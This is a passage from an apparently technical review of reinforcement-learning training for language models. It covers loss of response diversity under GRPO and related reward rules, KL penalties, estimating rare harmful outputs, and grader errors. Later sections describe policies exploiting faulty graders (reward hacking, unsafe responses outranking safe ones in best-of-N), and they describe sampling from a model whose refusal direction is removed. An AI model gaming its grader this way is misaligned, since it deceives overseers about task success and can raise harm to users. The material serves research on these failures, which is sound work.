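Rules that favour the best-off have almost no support when applied to people. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) exclude leximax, the mirror image of leximin, with an equity axiom that they say "requires no comments". A rule that followed only the best-off user would accept ruin for 999 users in exchange for a small gain to the one already doing best. When the rule is applied instead to sampled programs in a search for a faster one, 999 failures use up only computing time.

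## Which rules reduce diversity

Making many attempts helps a search only if the attempts differ. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's responses more alike, even when several kinds of response are equally good. Different papers attribute this to averaging the rewards, the group size or the KL penalty, and they measure the loss of diversity in different ways.

### Answers, methods, entropy and pass@k

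The simplest measure of diversity counts the distinct final answers in a sample. To count distinct methods, researchers group responses by approach, using a language-model judge or an embedding model, which maps similar texts to nearby vectors. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the next token or over whole methods. Pass@k with a large $k$ shows whether the policy can still reach a right answer.

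These measures can disagree, as three policies for the same mathematics problem show:

| Policy | Distinct answers in ten samples | Distinct correct methods | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, one method, new wording each time | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Always right, two methods equally often | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Right half the time by one method, otherwise a new wrong answer | about 6 | 1 | 99.9% |

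The first two policies could also have the same token entropy, because varied wording raises it as much as varied reasoning does. Pass@k doesn't distinguish them either, because it falls only when a policy loses every way of reaching the right answer on some problems.

*ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026) found that measures of diversity disagreed in a 2-billion-parameter model. Its method prompts the model for a second approach to problems it already solves, then trains on that approach. On hard MATH problems, a judge found 0.25 more correct methods per problem than under GRPO. The best pass@16 during training was about the same, at 89.8% compared with 91.0% for GRPO, but pass@1 after 6,000 steps was 55.5%, compared with 69.7% for GRPO. The claim that a training method "preserves diversity" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

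### How one of two good methods takes over

Suppose a policy solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time and by geometry 10% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Both methods always give the right answer, so they have the same advantage. But algebra turns up in twice as many samples, so training reinforces it twice as often.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the consequence for a policy with a separate logit (the raw score behind a probability) for each response. Under exact gradient updates on the mean, the ratio between two responses changes at the rate

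$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\pi_iA_i-\pi_jA_j$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$ and $A_i$ its advantage. If the advantages are equal and positive, the more common response pulls further ahead. Even two perfectly balanced methods don't stay balanced in practice. A group that happens to contain three algebra solutions and one geometry solution makes algebra more common, the next group is then likely to contain more algebra, and nothing in the update pushes back.

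In the example, algebra initially accounts for 67% of the correct responses. Solving the equations with all wrong responses treated as one shows this share rising to 83% when the policy is right 90% of the time, and to 93% when it is right 99% of the time.

Every mixture of algebra and geometry has the same expected reward, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that the expected reward itself causes the collapse. The imbalance grows because of how gradient steps change the logits. If each step instead changed each response's log-probability by that response's advantage, plus a constant shared by all responses, algebra would stay exactly twice as common as geometry. Language models share parameters between responses, so their training may not follow either calculation closely.

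GRPO seems to concentrate probability on fewer correct methods. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove in *G2RPO* that, in the limit of large groups and barring exact ties, one correct method eventually takes all the probability among the correct ones. The probabilities of the wrong answers even out, because the common ones lose probability fastest. They also sampled 16 responses per problem from two models and clustered the correct ones. GRPO reduced the average number of clusters from 2.35 to 1.97 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 3.36 to 1.45 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

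### Group size and rare correct solutions

A small group may contain no example of a rare correct method. *F-GRPO* (2026) calculates how often GRPO makes an update without having sampled one. Let $p$ be the success probability and $s$ the probability of the rare correct method. A group of $G$ responses misses the method with probability $(1-s)^G$. Some of these groups are all correct or all wrong and produce no update, so we subtract them:

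$$(1-s)^G-(p-s)^G-(1-p)^G$$

For a problem that the policy solves half the time, with a rare method that appears in 5% of responses, this gives:

| Group size | Chance of an update | Chance of an update that misses the method | Share of updates that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| 8 | 99% | 66% | 66% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 19% | 19% |

The chance of making an update that misses the rare method is highest for groups of five, at 72%. *F-GRPO* therefore argues that medium-sized groups pose the greatest risk to diversity. Small groups often produce no update, and large groups usually include the rare method.

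Training runs with Qwen2.5-7B fit this pattern. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

Solutions that were correct but rare before training also lost the most probability with groups of eight and the least with groups of two. However, the last column of the earlier table shows that an update from a group of two is the most likely to miss the rare method. Training with groups of two probably preserves diversity because the model learns less, which its low pass@1 also suggests. Comparing the runs at equal accuracy would help separate the effect of group size from the effect of how much the model learned.

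F-GRPO multiplies each advantage by the group's failure rate or its square root. The first version is the reweighting by failure rate described earlier. Both versions reduce training on problems the policy already solves. Across three models and three base algorithms, the change raised pass@256 in mathematics by 3.5 points on average.

### What max@k and the soft-max change

If algebraic and geometric solutions to a problem both always pass, every mixture of the two produces the same rewards. A rule that combines only those rewards gives every mixture the same score, so it can't reward a policy for using both methods instead of one.

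With pass-or-fail rewards, the rules differ only in how much weight they give each prompt, so training on a single prompt follows the same path under all of them. With exact updates, algebra accounts for 93% of the correct responses when accuracy reaches 99%, whether the rule is the mean, GRPO, pass@4 or the soft-max.

The rules differ in speed. At the same learning rate, GRPO with large groups takes about 15% as many steps as the mean to go from 90% to 99% accuracy in the example. Pass@4 takes tens of thousands of times as many steps as the mean, so in practice training stops well before the model uses only algebra. The soft-max rule slows training less than pass@4 does, because its weight on solved prompts stays well above zero.

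Once every response in a group is correct, max@k and the soft-max give them all an advantage of zero, whether the responses use one method or eight. Both rules therefore preserve diversity as a by-product of not updating on solved prompts, which probably explains part of RS-GRPO's larger number of unique answers. Majority-vote training, by contrast, directly rewards agreement on an answer.

Diversity can raise the score when methods differ in their rewards. Under max@4, the best policy for the broken database mixed Direct with Long shot because Direct was reliable and Long shot was occasionally excellent. Maximal lotteries also produce a mixture when people's preferences form a cycle. But neither rule favors keeping both methods when they do equally well.

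### How much of the collapse comes from the KL penalty

The KL penalty can't explain the losses of diversity above. The main GRPO runs in *F-GRPO* had no penalty, and neither did the ones by Rad and colleagues or Duan and Thomson. When *F-GRPO* added a penalty to ordinary GRPO with groups of eight, pass@256 rose from 64.1% to 72.0%, more than with the F-GRPO method, and pass@1 stayed almost the same. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly found that diversity keeps declining without a penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

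But a penalty doesn't guarantee diversity. Under standard RLHF, two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio, so if the reference model uses algebra nine times as often as geometry, the best policy does too. A weaker penalty also amplifies small differences in reward. With penalty strength $\lambda$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by $e^{0.1/\lambda}$, which is 1.3 at $\lambda=0.4$ and 12 at $\lambda=0.04$.

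GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a weak KL penalty or equal rewards, often make a concentrated policy optimal. In those settings, a better optimiser would only reach that policy more reliably. They instead rescale the rewards so that the optimal policy gives substantial probability to all high-reward responses.

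*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers pass-or-fail rewards as the penalty approaches zero. In that limit, the best policy is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions. This policy would keep plenty of diversity, but a real network may be unable to represent it exactly, and the best policy it can represent may look quite different.

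His toy example has five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single response. If the objective is the mean reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, the second policy scores higher when $\lambda$ is below about 0.064. A weak penalty can therefore favor a policy that is slightly more accurate but much less diverse.

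The form of the penalty also affects diversity. The usual form averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the policy's own responses, so the penalty can be small even if the policy abandons one of the reference model's methods. The alternative averages over the reference model's responses, so the penalty is large if the policy abandons any of those methods. Most papers call the usual form reverse KL and the alternative forward KL, but Vojnovic and Yun swap the names.

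*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes GRPO's loss of diversity to the usual form of the penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *The Choice of Divergence*. They built a model that could answer database questions in five styles, trained it further, and sampled 32 answers to each question. With the usual penalty, most answers were in one style, while the alternative penalty preserved much more variety. However, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that the usual form gave better results on mathematics, probably because the alternative kept entropy higher than was useful.

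Vojnovic and Yun showed that GRPO's original penalty estimate has the gradient of the alternative form of the penalty at the current policy, so we may not be able to tell from a paper's stated formula which form its code applied.

### Giving rare methods more credit

If neither the rule nor the penalty restores the balance, developers can adjust the rewards. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, six by algebra and two by geometry, and each method counts as an outcome. The rewards become 1.33 and 4, and GRPO then gives each algebra solution an advantage of −0.58 and each geometry solution 1.73. Without this division, the group would produce no update under the rules above.

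In a grid world with four equally good peaks, GRPO put most of its probability on one peak, while this method covered all four. The method aims to give each answer probability in proportion to its reward, so if the only two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.5, the worse one should get a third of the probability. That makes sense for proposing candidate molecules, but not for answering a user who wants the best advice.

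Rad and colleagues add a bonus to the advantage instead. If a group's correct responses fall into $K$ clusters, and cluster $j$ contains a share $y_j$ of them, each response in that cluster gets

$$c\left(\frac{1}{Ky_j}-1\right)$$

with $c=1.5$ in the main experiments. Spreading out the correct methods would by itself slow the decline in wrong answers, so wrong responses get an adjustment to compensate. Suppose a group of 16 has six algebra solutions, two geometry solutions and eight unrelated wrong answers. The advantages are:

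| Response | GRPO | G2RPO |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, correct | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Geometry, correct | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Wrong | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 6.40 correct clusters per problem and the 14-billion-parameter model with 10.25, far more than before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 1.4 to 7.9 points higher than with GRPO. The cluster counts are less convincing than the accuracy, because the bonus used the same clustering as the measurement. The larger model averaged more than ten correct clusters among at most 16 responses, so nearly every correct response counted as a separate method, and some of these may differ only in wording.

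### Scoring the group as a set

A more general approach scores several responses together. Let $f$ be any score for a set of $n$ responses. The advantage of a response $y$ is the expected score of a set that contains it, minus the expected score of a random set:

$$A(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(y,Y_2,\dots,Y_n)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\big]$$

Here the $Y$s are independent samples from the policy. If $f$ is the highest reward, this is the max@k advantage again, and training can estimate it from subsets of a larger group in the same way. But $f$ can also depend directly on what the responses contain, while an aggregation rule uses only their rewards.

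Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, set $f$ to the set's mean reward multiplied by its number of distinct methods divided by $n$. A language model judges which responses share a method. Take a group of eight in which seven responses are correct and use the same method, with sets of four:

| Eighth response | Its advantage | Advantage of each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, new method | 0.125 | −0.018 |
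| Wrong, new method | 0.063 | −0.009 |
| Wrong, same method | −0.031 | 0.004 |

In the second row, training reinforces a wrong answer and discourages seven correct ones. Orney and colleagues intend this, because a new approach may need practice before it succeeds. The rule would be a poor choice for an agent whose failed experiments do damage.

The Poly-EPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on mathematics with groups of eight responses. On some tests, the original model overtook the GRPO-trained model at 32 attempts per problem. It also overtook a model trained using GRPO with a separate bonus for unusual methods. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20%. On two artificial tasks with unlimited correct strategies, GRPO quickly settled on one strategy, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many. The judge is a weak point because a policy could learn to make the same method look new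 to it.

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's advantage and adds a separate credit for diversity. It computes each response's mean similarity $m$ to the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages $-\log(1+m)$ over the group. A response's credit is how much removing it lowers this average. In a group with three identical responses and one completely different one, the different response gets 0.31 and the others get −0.11 each. For the limit of large groups, the paper derives the influence function of this measure, which plays the same role for diversity as the influence functions in earlier sections do for rewards.

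Wrong responses receive the credit as well as right ones, but accuracy still improved. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@1 on six benchmarks rose from 47.2% with GRPO to 52.8%. A 3-billion-parameter model was also trained on a puzzle that asks for a sum with a given result. With groups of seven, the number of problems with at least two different solutions rose from 351 to 415, and the average number of distinct solutions to these problems rose from 2.3 to 3.5.

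*Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, trains models on a task that requires variety, picking an item at random from a list. With $L$ valid items, a valid choice earns $1-(v-1/L)$, where $v$ is that item's share of the group's valid choices, and an invalid choice earns −1. An item that becomes too common earns less than the others, so the reward pushes the policy back towards equal probabilities.

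Their method, GAPO, also made responses more varied outside the training task. Before this training, Qwen2.5-32B gave an average of 24 different answers when asked 500 times to name something from an open category, such as a city or a celebrity. Afterwards, it gave an average of 147. On eight creative writing tasks, the average embedding distance between responses rose from 0.20 to 0.41. Giving every answer equal probability suits a request for a random city, but not a question where some answers are better than others.

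### A separate policy for each attempt

Even a perfectly varied policy wastes attempts, because independent samples can repeat a method. If a policy uses five methods equally often, five samples include all five only 3.84% of the time. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) therefore train five policies together and take one response from each. The policies share a language model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights.

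If policy $i$ solves a prompt with probability $p_i$, the chance that at least one policy succeeds is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. Raising $p_i$ increases this chance in proportion to $\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j)$, the probability that all the others fail. Each policy therefore gains most by learning to solve prompts that the others fail, even without an explicit reward for diversity. Two policies that each solve a different half of the problems have a pass@2 of 100%, while a single policy that solves every problem half the time has a pass@2 of 75%.

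On Sudoku puzzles, pass@5 rose from 74.2% with one policy to 80.3% with five. Making the single adapter five times larger gave no improvement. The five policies specialised strongly, with 44.0% of puzzles solved by exactly one of them and only 6.0% by all five. Choosing one of the five at random for each attempt did worse than using each of them once, so the benefit depends on running the whole set. Pass@1 was lower than with a single policy on most of the four tasks, which makes the method a poor fit for users who see only one response.

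## Rare harmful outputs and grader errors

An aggregation rule can only weigh responses that the policy produces during training, so it cannot penalise a disastrous response that never appears in a sampled group. When one does appear, the update still depends on the grader scoring it correctly.

### How often a group contains a rare harm

If a harmful response has probability $\rho$, a group of $G$ responses contains at least one with probability $1-(1-\rho)^G$. For groups of 16:

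| Probability of harm | Chance that a group contains it | Average number of groups until one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

Training rarely repeats one prompt hundreds of times. With 16 responses per prompt in each of ten passes through the data, a harmful response with a probability of 0.01% has a 98% chance of never appearing for a given prompt. It is more likely to appear somewhere in training if many prompts share the same fault. A batch of 1,000 such prompts produces 16,000 responses, of which 1.6 are harmful on average, and training against those may make the fault rarer on the other prompts too.

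Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that progress also slows as training succeeds, because a rarer response gets fewer direct updates. The equation used earlier for algebra and geometry shows by how much. If the policy has one harmless response and one harmful one, and the harmless one earns $\Delta$ more, exact updates on the mean give

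$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=-2\rho(1-\rho)\Delta$$

Halving $\rho$ therefore takes about 100 times as long at 0.01% as at 1%.

A rule that gives more weight to the worst responses increases the effect of each sampled disaster, but by less than the formulas suggest. Suppose disasters earn −4, everything else earns 1, and the disaster rate $\rho$ is 0.01%. With exact updates, a disaster has an advantage of −145 under the soft-min rule with $\beta=-1$, compared with −5 under the mean. But in a group of 16 responses with one disaster, the observed disaster rate is 6%. Computed from that group, the disaster's advantage is −13.5 under soft-min and −4.7 under the mean, so most of the extra weight is lost.

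### Measuring a harm with a less safe model

For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled five safety-trained models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74.0% of them got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

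A language-model judge labelled these responses. At this scale, a judge that flags one in 10,000 harmless responses as harmful would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if every response were harmless.

To avoid sampling so many responses, Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions, find the direction associated with refusing, and partly remove it as the model writes. If $q$ is this unsafe version and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, they estimate the probability of harm under the original policy $\pi$ as

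$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i),\qquad y_i\sim q$$

The ratio corrects for the unsafe version producing harmful responses too often. The estimate is right on average as long as $q$ can produce every response that $\pi$ can.

Suppose the policy's true probability of a harmful response is 0.01%, and the unsafe version responds harmfully 20% of the time. If every harmful response had the same ratio, 0.0005, then 500 samples would give an estimate with a standard error of about 9% of the true value. Sampling from the policy itself would need about 1.25 million responses for the same precision. Real ratios vary widely, so the measured reduction is much smaller. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

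The estimate becomes unstable because the ratio is a product over tokens. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token response 5% more probability than the unsafe version does, the ratio is about 17,000. The worst case is a harmful response that the policy produces more often than the unsafe version does. Suppose half of the harm in the example comes from a kind of response that the unsafe version produces once in 100,000 samples. In 99.5% of attempts, 500 samples contain no such response, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other 0.5%, one such response with a ratio of 5 makes the estimate about 100 times too high.

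Stronger steering produces more harmful samples but also makes the unsafe version less like the policy. Angell and colleagues therefore either mix the two models' next-token probabilities or let the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and the policy write the rest. In the second case, the later tokens cancel out of the ratio. They choose the settings automatically using a tenth of the requests. The method requires access to the model's weights.

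*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model, without an unsafe version, and repeatedly shifts sampling towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a similar technique from physics and warns that finding one failure does not establish how likely it is.

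Rewording a request can make a rare harmful answer common. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. The first figure is too small to check with 10,000 direct samples. If training sampled responses in groups of 16, a 28% chance would put at least one harmful answer in 99.5% of groups. Rewording prompts may therefore be an easy way to bring a rare harm into training, although Angell and colleagues did not test this.

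### Training a sampler to find low-reward responses

Developers can also plant the hazards themselves. In SafeTask, about one episode in eight contains one, but this works only for hazards that somebody has thought of. RePULSe, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, instead trains a second language model to look for bad responses. Its target is

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},\qquad \beta<0$$

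which favours responses that earn low rewards but that the policy might still plausibly give. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw responses from the sampler $q$ and move $q$ closer to $\sigma$.
2. Give each of these responses a weight proportional to $\pi e^{\beta r}/q$, scaled so that the weights sum to 1.
3. Draw a separate set of responses from the policy and compute the ordinary update for the mean reward.
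4. Apply that update, and also lower the log-probability of the sampler's responses in proportion to their weights.

The target weights responses exactly as the soft-min rule does, so RePULSe in effect trains on a combination of the mean and the soft-min rule. It adds a way to find the responses that dominate the soft-min update. But the weights sum to 1 even when the sampler finds nothing bad, and training then lowers the probability of ordinary responses.

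In a toy test, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of offensive completions exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

They then trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between raising average return and avoiding very low rewards, even though it made half as many policy updates for the same number of samples. But with weaker KL penalties, where the policy was still far from converging, ordinary training with twice as many updates did better.

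The sampling limit also applies to the sampler, which has little to learn from if the starting model almost never produces a harmful response. A capable sampler would also be a risk, because it is a model trained to produce harmful responses and somebody could steal or leak it. In the larger experiments, a response counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a threshold, so those results can't show whether RePULSe reduces harmful responses that the reward model scores above the threshold.

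### When the grader overrates harmful responses

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when the grader does miss some harms. A system samples $N$ responses, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Their simplest example has three kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Share | Passes the filter | True reward | Spread of the grader's errors |
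|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39% | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, but missed by the filter | 1% | yes | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | no | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The grader's errors are normally distributed and average zero, so its scores are right on average for every kind of response. As $N$ increases from 1 to 8,192, the share of returned responses that are unsafe rises from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.20.

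A rough count explains the reversal. Among 8,192 samples, there are about 3,200 safe responses and 82 unsafe ones that pass the filter. The largest upward error among the safe responses is about 3.6 standard deviations, which brings that response's learned reward to roughly 1.5. An unsafe response needs an upward error of only 1.3 standard deviations to exceed that reward, and about eight of the 82 have an error that large. The chance that none of them does is about 0.04%.

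A large number of samples doesn't cause the failure on its own. When the grader's errors had the same spread for safe and unsafe responses, the share of unsafe choices fell to zero by $N=32$.

Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 adversarial prompts. With one reward model, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at $N=1$ to 13.4% at $N=256$. With another, using the same responses, filter and safety labels, it fell to 6.8%. The two reward models differed in how often they ranked an unsafe response above every safe one.

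### From selection to training

Choosing the best of $N$ responses leaves the policy unchanged, and training groups are much smaller than 8,192. But training repeats the selection, and each update affects what the next group contains. In the three-class example, a rule would push the policy in the wrong direction if a policy that gives only the safe kind of response would score higher after a small shift towards the unsafe kind.

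The mean would not favour a shift towards unsafe responses, because the errors cancel and 0.2 is less than 0.8. Max@2 would, because the higher learned reward is expected to be 0.98 for one safe and one unsafe response, compared with 0.91 for two safe ones. The soft-max rule also favours the shift once $\beta$ exceeds 1.25, which is below the value of 2 that Jiang and colleagues recommend, though the effect of any $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. A mild preference for the highest-scoring responses can therefore reinforce unsafe ones.

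Averaging rewards protects against grader errors only when the errors cancel out. If the grader always overrates the same trick, the policy can learn the trick under any of these rules. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, describes an experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted the word "python", and single-attempt accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a faulty acceptance happened only half the time, the policy did not exploit it because the trick's average reward was too low.

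That protection may fail on hard prompts. A trick that works half the time would lower the pass rate on a prompt the policy already passes 86% of the time, but would raise it tenfold on a prompt the policy passes 5% of the time. Pass@4 gives the harder prompt nearly 300 times the weight of the easier one, so it concentrates training where an unreliable trick raises the pass rate most.

Grader errors are also more dangerous when many prompts share them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that training amplified tricks that worked on many prompts and suppressed those that worked on few. The effect of errors also depends on the starting policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, training raised the acceptance rate but lowered correctness. This did not happen when a tenth were wrong.

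A better grader helps under any rule for combining rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a grader that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time with one that agreed 92% of the time. On an independent medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that an over-generous grader's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training the same starting model with an exact grader raised the true reward to 0.871.

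### Heavy-tailed rewards and the KL penalty

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to stop a policy from exploiting grader errors. The penalty can fail when rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a reward above $r$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in $r$.

Suppose the reference model gives an overrated response with probability $q_0$, and the policy raises this to $s$. The KL divergence is then roughly $s\ln(s/q_0)$. For a fixed $s$, this grows only logarithmically as the response gets rarer, so under a fixed KL limit, $s$ needs to shrink only about as fast as $1/\ln(1/q_0)$. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the highest rewards grow faster than $\ln(1/q_0)$ as $q_0$ falls. The policy can therefore gain any amount of expected reward within the limit by raising the probability of a response that is rare enough.

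Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose using a Rényi divergence instead. The version of order 2 is

$$D_2=\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

The Rényi divergence squares the probability ratio, so it penalizes a large increase in a tiny probability more than the KL divergence does. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand gives a KL divergence of 0.006 and a Rényi divergence of 0.69. If the grader mistakenly gives that response 10,000 points, the increase adds about 10 to the expected reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how much the expected reward can rise.

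The experiments testing this used GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a small reward model for training and a stronger one to check the results. Raising the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10, while keeping its sign, created heavy tails. With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, while the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, the score from the stronger model rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when the policy searched for nonsensical strings of tokens that fooled the reward model used for training.

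The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties. Every run used the same penalty coefficient, but the Rényi divergences tested are never smaller than the KL divergence, so those policies faced a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might have prevented some of the collapse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that common reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. A Rényi penalty also penalises rare, excellent responses along with overrated ones, so it would hold back the kind of search that max@k is meant to help.

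### One overrated and one underrated response

Rules that favour the worst responses have the opposite weakness, as in the earlier case of a crashed test program. To see both weaknesses at once, take a group of eight answers to the database prompt. Three fix the problem and earn 1, and three do nothing and earn 0. The grader gives 3 to a seventh answer that also does nothing. The eighth fixes the problem, but the test program crashes and the grader gives it −4. The advantages computed from this group are:

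| Rule | Fixes (1) | Does nothing (0) | Overrated (3) | Underrated (−4) | Larger error's advantage ÷ gap between 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | −0.25 | 2.75 | −4.25 | 4.3 |
| Soft-max, $\beta=1$ | −0.30 | −0.74 | 4.14 | −1.00 | 9.4 |
| Soft-min, $\beta=-1$ | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 | −6.43 | 75 |
| Median | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

For the median, the table omits the reward density and sets the step size to 1. The last column compares the larger of the two mistaken advantages with the group's training signal for fixing the problem rather than doing nothing.

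Under the soft-max rule, only the overrated answer has a positive advantage, so training makes even the answers that fixed the problem less likely. The crash does little damage because its advantage is only slightly lower than the advantage for doing nothing. Under the soft-min rule, the overrated answer is harmless, but the crash dominates the update. Fixing the problem and doing nothing get almost the same advantage, and training mainly teaches the model to avoid a correct answer.

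If the crash's reward were −4,000 instead, its advantage under the soft-min rule could not fall below −7 in a group of eight, but the gap between fixing the problem and doing nothing would disappear. Under the mean, the crash's advantage has no lower limit.

Under the median, both misgraded answers get an advantage with the wrong sign, but its magnitude is no larger than any other answer's. The same limit would apply to a truly disastrous answer. If developers only subtract the median as a baseline, the misgraded answers get advantages of 2.5 and −4.5, similar to those under the mean.

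### Most alarms may be false

When real harm is rare, even an accurate grader produces mostly false alarms. Suppose disasters make up 0.01% of responses, and the grader flags all of them but also flags 1% of harmless responses. About 99% of the flagged responses are then harmless. CVaR and the soft-min rule would put nearly all of their extra weight on these mistakes, and a sampler trained to find low rewards would learn to find them too.

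Random false alarms mostly add noise, but systematic ones teach the policy the wrong behavior. For example, if the grader flags every response that contains a delete command, the policy learns to avoid a command that users sometimes need.

Only about 1% of responses are flagged, so checking them again takes little extra work. If a second grader is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, false alarms fall to about 0.01% of responses, and about half of the responses flagged by both graders are real disasters. If both graders make the same mistakes, the second check removes none of the false alarms.
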